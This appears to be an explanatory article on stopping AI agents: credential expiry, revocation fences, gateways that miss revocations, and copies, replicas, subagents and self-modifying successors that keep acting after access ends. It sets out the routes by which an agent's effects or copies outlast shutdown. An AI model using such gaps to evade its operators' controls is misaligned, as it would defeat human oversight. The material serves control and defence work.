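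The faster methods also stop healthy agents sooner when communication fails. Parakhin's agent with 50 operations per credential would stop half a tick after losing contact with the issuer. With Deochake's recommended settings, a healthy group of agents stops after 40 seconds without heartbeats, which he calls unacceptable for critical work. He suggests sending heartbeats over two network paths, issuing some heartbeats in advance, or accepting older heartbeats for a grace period. Only the last two measures give a stopped parent's children extra time. A grace period of six intervals would raise the limit from 40 seconds to 100.

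Operators can avoid part of this trade-off by using long-lived credentials and denying access at the verifier when they need to. An issuer outage then does little harm, and the operator can still cut off a program within minutes at every service that receives the new rule.

*Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026) proposes removing the expiry date altogether. The proposal, which comes from the security company WinMagic and isn't a standard, treats frequent renewal as a precaution for keys that a thief can copy. It would instead keep the key in hardware that it can't leave, and make it usable only while the workload is present and its software passes certain checks. Such a credential would keep working without a connection to an issuer, where one that needs regular renewal would fail. But a running program that kept passing the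 checks could use it indefinitely. Since there would be no renewal to refuse, the operator would have to make one of the required conditions fail or deny the program access at each service.

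## Does ending an AI agent's access shut the agent down?

Ending an agent's access does not by itself shut the agent down. The agent can keep running, and work it started earlier can continue. An email it has scheduled will still go out, and another agent it has asked for help will keep working with its own credentials. Shutdown requires ending both the agent's activity and its effects, so letting a credential expire is not enough.

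### Four things an operator may want to end

An operator who wants to "stop the agent" could mean any of the four things in this table.

| What to end | When it has ended | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One credential's validity | Every service rejects that credential | The agent, with a renewed or different credential |
| The agent's access | Every service refuses the agent, whatever credential it presents | The process, and work that other programs are doing for it |
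| The running process | The agent's program has stopped everywhere it was running | Queued jobs, other agents, copies of its credentials |
| Effects already in motion | Each pending job has finished or somebody has cancelled it | The results of finished actions, such as sent emails |

Suppose the company in the billing example also has an AI agent that chases unpaid invoices. The agent uses an hour-long token to access the company's own services, and its runtime renews the token after 48 minutes. At 13:40 the operator discovers that the agent is working from an old list and that most of the customers on it have already paid. He tells the company's issuer to refuse the agent's renewals.

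| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:00 | The agent receives a company token, valid to 14:00 |
| 13:10 | It queues 5,000 payment reminders, to go out at 18:00 |
| 13:20 | It asks a second agent to phone the 40 largest debtors |
| 13:30 | It obtains a token from the bank for collecting direct debits, valid to 21:30 |
| 13:40 | The operator tells the company's issuer to refuse renewals |
| 13:48 | The issuer refuses to renew the company token |
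| 14:00 | The company token expires |
| 18:00 | The mail program sends the 5,000 reminders |
| 21:30 | The bank's token expires |

The company token expires at 14:00 as the operator intended, but most of the harm comes from activity that doesn't need it. The mail queue checked the agent's token when it accepted the job at 13:10, and the program that sends the emails has its own credentials. The second agent has its own identity, so its runtime keeps renewing its token. The bank runs a separate token issuer, and nobody has told the bank about the problem. Revoking the company token at 13:40 would have ended access to the company's services 20 minutes sooner, but it wouldn't have stopped the reminders, the phone calls or the direct debits.

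The operator has several other options at 13:40, and none of them is enough alone.

| Action at 13:40 | Company token | Bank's token | Agent's process | Second agent | Reminders at 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse renewals | Works until 14:00 | Works until 21:30 | Runs | Runs | Go out |
| Deny the agent at the company's services | Refused within minutes | Works until 21:30 | Runs | Runs | Go out |
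| Kill the process | Only a copy elsewhere can use it | Only a copy elsewhere can use it | Ends, unless something restarts it | Runs | Go out |
| Delete the queued job | Still renewed | Works until 21:30 | Runs | Runs | Don't go out |

Killing the process is probably the most urgent step, since it stops the agent from starting anything new. But the agent's memory may hold the only convenient record of what it has queued and whom it has asked for help, so the operator should save that record first if he can do it quickly. The stop button in the agent's own software may not be enough. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that their stop controls didn't reliably prevent later effects.

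### Three successful steps and a late effect

Zhu and Wang give an example in which an agent's task is cancelled, its token is revoked and its process has exited, but an effect still follows. An operator who saw those three things happen might reasonably think the agent had stopped.

In the paper's example, a program on a remote server works under two separate grants of authority, called roots. One might come from the sales department and the other from the support department. The sales task makes a reservation with an outside provider and puts a message in a queue that survives restarts. The shutdown software then cancels the sales task and receives a reply that the cancellation succeeded. It revokes the token that started the task and sees that the local process has exited. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the remote program can still read it and turn the reservation into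 a purchase.

Deleting the remote program would prevent the purchase, but it would also end the program's work for support, which nobody wanted to stop. If the program keeps running, it might finish the cancelled sales job under the permission it has from support.

Zhu and Wang make this case by reasoning, without revoking a real token or watching a real provider complete a purchase. They worked out what each of the three steps guarantees and found a sequence of events that satisfies all three guarantees and still ends in an effect. That is enough to refute the claim that the three steps prove a shutdown, but it doesn't show how often late effects happen in practice.

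### How to establish that nothing is left

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for ending everything that depends on one grant of authority:

1. The issuer permanently retires the grant, so nobody can obtain new permissions under it.
2. Every service where the grant could cause an effect sets up a fence, a rule that refuses any later action under the grant, including actions that somebody queued earlier.
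3. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence was in place and what is still pending.
4. A separate program compares the reports and decides whether anything is left.

The second step would stop the payment reminders. If the mail program had a fence by 13:45, it would reject the job at 18:00, even though the queue had properly accepted that job at 13:10. The fence has to be at the point where the email leaves, because a check at the entrance to the queue would miss jobs already in it.

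The reports also have to account for messages in transit. Suppose a service sends a message to the mail queue and then reports that its outbox is empty. The mail queue, which hasn't received the message yet, reports that it has nothing to send. Both reports are true, but neither includes the message. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique number and require a matching record that its recipient accepted it, that a fence rejected it, or that it expired under an enforced deadline.

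The procedure has three possible results. "Quiescent" means the retired grant can't cause any further effects at the listed services. "Not quiescent" means some work is known to remain, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. An indeterminate result never becomes quiescent just because time passes without visible activity.

Expiry can count as evidence in this procedure only if the services have a trustworthy clock and known limits on clock differences and delays, and if the expiry covers any work that came from the credential. In the invoice example, the expiry at 14:00 would be good evidence that the company token no longer works, but not evidence about the bank's token, the second agent or the mail queue, because each continues without the company token.

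### What the tests of this procedure show

Zhu and Wang ran their software on 17 prepared test cases. The most informative ones tested whether a service would accept an effect that a worker program had scheduled before the shutdown began.

| Steps taken | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancel the task and retire the grant | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancel the task, retire the grant and set up a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
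| Restart the system after setting up the fence | 1 | Refused |
| Try the effect from a process with outdated information | 1 | Refused |

In the first five cases, the worker acknowledged the cancellation and then attempted the effect. Only the fence stopped the attempt, since retiring the grant had no effect on a worker that already had its permission. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that they had deliberately falsified.

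The tests didn't involve a real queue, issuer or outside service. Their "effects" were harmless records that a program on the same computer accepted or refused. The tests are useful evidence that the software does what its designers intended, and they separate the effect of the fence from that of cancellation. They don't show that a bank or mail provider would install such a fence, or that it would work there.

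The guarantee covers only services on a list drawn up beforehand, and it assumes that every relevant action passes through one of them. If the agent has found a route that isn't on the list, the procedure can report success while that route stays open. If a service can neither report its pending work nor enforce a fence, the result is indeterminate, possibly forever.

Even a quiescent result doesn't mean that every process has stopped. The remote program in the counterexample may still be working for support, as it should. The procedure also doesn't undo anything. If the mail program had sent the reminders before its fence was in place, the operator would have a record of them, but 5,000 customers would already have received them.

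Listing the services is probably the hardest part in practice. An operator who knows everywhere an agent can have an effect has already done much of the work of controlling it, and the list is harder to keep current if the agent finds new tools as it runs. The procedure is still useful without a complete list because it makes the operator state which services they have checked.

### A revocation that arrives but doesn't take effect

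A revocation can also fail at the services that are supposed to enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* using gateways, programs that check an agent's requests before passing them to tools. Each gateway stored a copy of the agent's permission so it didn't have to contact the issuer for every request.

The researchers set up eight gateways on separate AWS machines. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent revocation messages to two receivers, each serving four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between the second receiver and its gateways. That receiver still got the message, stored it and acknowledged it, so Keycloak recorded a successful delivery. But the revocation never reached the receiver's four gateways, which went on accepting requests.

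The researchers sent 225 requests after the revocation, and 112 took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When the connection worked, the gateways refused all 225 requests.

Liu and colleagues assigned 112 of the 225 requests to the four gateways they were going to cut off, so the figure of 112 reflects the experiment's design and isn't a failure rate. If they had cut off one gateway instead of four, about an eighth of the requests would have taken effect. The experiment shows what happens when this connection breaks, but they say it doesn't estimate how often that happens.

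The experiment is stronger evidence on a narrower point, which is that an acknowledgement doesn't prove that a revocation is working. Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

- The issuer records the revocation.
- It queues a message about it.
- The receiver acknowledges the message.
- The receiver stores the message.
- Every gateway starts enforcing the revocation and confirms this.
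- No forbidden effect occurs during a fixed observation period.

In the experiment, the second receiver reached the fourth stage, but its gateways never reached the fifth. An operator looking at Keycloak's records would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Keycloak wouldn't have sent the message again, since it had already received the acknowledgement.

Liu and colleagues also tested three rules for deciding when a revocation is complete, using eight prepared cases of which only one was complete. Treating a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored the message wrongly counted all seven incomplete cases as complete. Requiring confirmation from every gateway gave the wrong answer in five cases, because some effects had still occurred or nobody had finished checking for them. The full six-stage rule was right in all eight, but it required an independent check of the files and databases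 the agent could change, which an operator may not have for an outside service.

### What a live agent did after revocation

Most of the requests in these experiments came from a prepared list. In a further test, Liu and colleagues used an agent that ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and chose each step after seeing the result of the last. They gave it ten tasks involving files and databases, and revoked its permission after its first request in each run.

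| | Revocation reached the gateway | Revocation stopped at the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later requests | 17 | 18 |
| Later requests | 31 | 344 |
| Requests allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

When the gateway refused its requests, the agent stopped after about two attempts per run. When the revocation didn't get through, the agent kept working and made about 19 further requests per run, with no way to detect that anyone had withdrawn its permission.

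The agent was not very capable. It completed only four tasks correctly in 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation. A better agent might make fewer requests because it would finish sooner, or more because it would keep trying other ways after a refusal. The number of changes is therefore a poor guide to how other agents would behave, but the absence of changes when the gateways refused the requests is encouraging.

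The broken connection is a good reason to refuse renewals as well as revoke permissions, since a gateway that never receives a revocation can still check whether a permission has expired. Each permission in Liu and colleagues' model has an expiry time, but the researchers restored the connection instead of waiting for permissions to expire, so they didn't test this. Refusing renewals would fail if the gateway didn't check the expiry time of its stored permission. It also wouldn't help with the 18:00 reminders, because the mail program doesn't use the agent's permission by then.

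### Copies, replicas and subagents

If a copy of an agent runs where nothing renews its credential, it loses access when the credential expires, as a thief with a stolen token would. If the copy runs inside the operator's own deployment, the runtime renews its credential, so the copy keeps its access like the original.

Suppose a copy of the invoice agent is running on a machine that the company doesn't control, with a copy of the company token. It loses access to the company's services at 14:00 but keeps running. It still has any data it has already read, it can use services that don't require the company's credentials, and if it also has the bank's token, it can collect direct debits until 21:30. The operator can't kill its process. Of the four things he might want to end, the copy's credentials and its access to his own services are the easiest for him to end. Short lifetimes are therefore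 more valuable against an outside copy than against the original, which he can switch off.

Replicas are extra copies of an agent that the operator's own system runs, usually to share the work. If the invoice agent has three replicas, each gets its own credential, which its runtime renews. Killing one leaves the other two running, and Kubernetes may start a replacement within seconds.

Subagents are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) notes that agents can start and end other agents continuously, often with limited human oversight. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a subagent may also have its own credentials. Revoking the parent agent's credential then does not affect the subagent unless the issuer or the services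 link the two credentials, as happens with heartbeat credentials.

| Agent | Who renews its credential | What expiry does |
|---|---|---|
| The original deployment | Its runtime | Nothing, while renewals succeed |
| A replica | Its runtime | Nothing, while renewals succeed |
| A subagent in the same deployment | Its runtime | Nothing, while renewals succeed |
| A copy elsewhere with only a copied token | Nobody | Ends the access that token gave, but not the process |
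| A copy elsewhere that the issuer accepts | The issuer, on request | Nothing, until the issuer refuses |

A copy may move from one row to another, for instance if an outside copy becomes able to renew its credentials, or if the operator disconnects a replica from the issuer.

A rule that denies the agent's identity at each service blocks the original agent, any replicas with the same identity, and an outside copy that presents the original's token. It doesn't block a subagent with a different identity, so the operator needs a record of which agents started which.

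### Agents that replace themselves

The record becomes harder to keep if an agent can change its own software. In a second paper, on agents that modify themselves, Zhu and Wang describe an agent that may spend up to 100 units of money and produces two modified successors. Someone checks each successor separately, finds it acceptable and gives it the original's permissions. Together, the two can now spend up to 200 units.

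Revocation has a similar gap. If the operator revokes the original agent's permission while one of its successors is offline, the successor may come back and present a permission it stored earlier. A service that doesn't know where that permission came from may accept it. Restoring an old version of the agent can also restore that version's permission, because its software is identical.

A short lifetime would help with the offline successor, because a stored one-hour token would have expired by the time the successor came back two days later. But if its runtime can request a new token when it reconnects, the successor becomes a running holder again and the short lifetime no longer protects against it. A short lifetime also doesn't prevent the doubled budget, because both successors renew their tokens normally.

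Zhu and Wang propose a central record that lists every version of the agent, its parent and its share of the original permission. When an operator revokes a version, services refuse every descendant that depends on it, starting with that descendant's next checked action. A descendant can continue only if somebody gives it new authority from an independent source. A restored version gets a new entry in the record and doesn't get back money that earlier versions spent.

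In a test of 32 prepared decisions, each run in two ways, the prototype gave the expected answer all 64 times. But it doesn't verify who is making a request. A real system would need to, or an outside copy could claim to be a registered agent.

### Does guidance on agent identity promise too much?

Guidance for companies often recommends short-lived credentials for agents, and some of it suggests that these will keep an agent's access in line with its owners' wishes. The evidence usually concerns theft. In *AI Security*, a guest article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Kolhe (2026), who works at the identity-software company Okta, argues that agents run for days or weeks and that their credentials outlast the purpose they were created for.

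Kolhe's main example is the breach of Salesloft Drift, a marketing service with an AI chat agent. In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to reach the data of more than 700 organisations. Many of the tokens were months old and still valid. Short lifetimes would probably have reduced the damage, at least if the attackers could not get replacements. But the attackers were using stolen copies of the tokens, so the case doesn't show whether expiry would have stopped Drift's own agent.

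In another of Kolhe's examples, an agent finishes its task on day 10, the employee responsible for it leaves on day 30, and on day 45 the agent reads customer data with a token valid for 90 days. Kolhe recommends short-lived credentials that renew automatically. That change alone would leave the agent with access on day 45, because its credentials would keep renewing. With hour-long tokens renewed every 48 minutes, it would have received about 1,050 new tokens since its task ended.

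Kolhe also says that tokens should renew only when the context allows it, and that the system should revoke them when the task ends. This would solve the problem, but somebody has to define when the task is over and make sure the issuer is notified.

The issuer may find this hard to judge. Surapani and colleagues distinguish a valid token from authority for a particular request, and argue that the system should check authority each time the agent uses a tool. The invoice agent's token was valid when the agent queued the reminders, and sending reminders was part of its job. The problem was the old customer list, which an issuer wouldn't normally see when renewing a token.

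### Tasks that last longer than tokens

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), published by the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, is more cautious. It gives the example of an agent that prepares for a new employee's arrival by ordering equipment, creating accounts and arranging benefits over several days or weeks. Short-lived tokens tied to a user's login don't suit this work, because the user won't stay logged in.

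South proposes giving the agent a lasting identity of its own that it can use to keep obtaining access. Each token can still be short-lived, but the agent's access lasts as long as the identity. The white paper warns that anyone who compromises such an agent could act across many systems for a long time.

It therefore says that revoking an agent's current credentials is "not enough" when a company retires the agent. The company should also delete the agent's identity and make sure every connected service removes the agent's permissions. This is sound advice and goes further than waiting for a token to expire. In the invoice example, it would also deal with the bank's token if the bank received the instruction and acted on it.

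Deleting the identity leaves the agent's process running and may leave the queued reminders in place. South says the company should transfer or shut down any resources the agent owns, which could include its queued jobs if someone has recorded them. The second agent has its own identity, so it would have to be dealt with separately.

South also describes revocation across a chain of agents as largely unsolved. Some tokens let an agent create a more restricted version for a subagent without contacting the issuer. If a user then revokes the first agent's access, there may be no immediate way to inform every service that accepts the restricted versions. An expiry time on the original token would help if the restricted versions can't outlast it, because services could enforce the expiry time offline.

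### Counting operations instead of minutes

Because nobody can guarantee prompt revocation everywhere, South recommends limiting how many operations an agent can perform with a credential. The white paper calls expiry by time "ill-suited for high-velocity agents", meaning agents that act quickly. It offers no measurements, but the argument makes sense. An agent that adjusts an advertising budget might make hundreds of changes in a few seconds, well before even a one-minute token expires.

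As with Parakhin's simulated limits, this works only if the issuer refuses the next credential. With a limit of 50 operations, an advertising agent that legitimately needs 400 changes would have to renew seven times, and an operator would be tempted to automate the renewals.

The services also need a shared count of the agent's operations. If eight gateways each keep their own count and allow 50 operations, the agent can perform 400. Checking a central counter on every request would prevent this, but a service that can do that can also check whether somebody has revoked the agent's permission.

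Operations can also differ greatly in their effects. The invoice agent queued 5,000 reminders with one operation and handed 40 phone calls to another agent with one more, so a limit of 50 operations wouldn't have affected either. For the advertising agent, a limit on how much money it can move would be safer than a limit on the number of changes, and South suggests that the service should enforce such budget limits. The mail program could likewise cap the number of emails the invoice agent can send in a day, and apply the cap when the emails go out.
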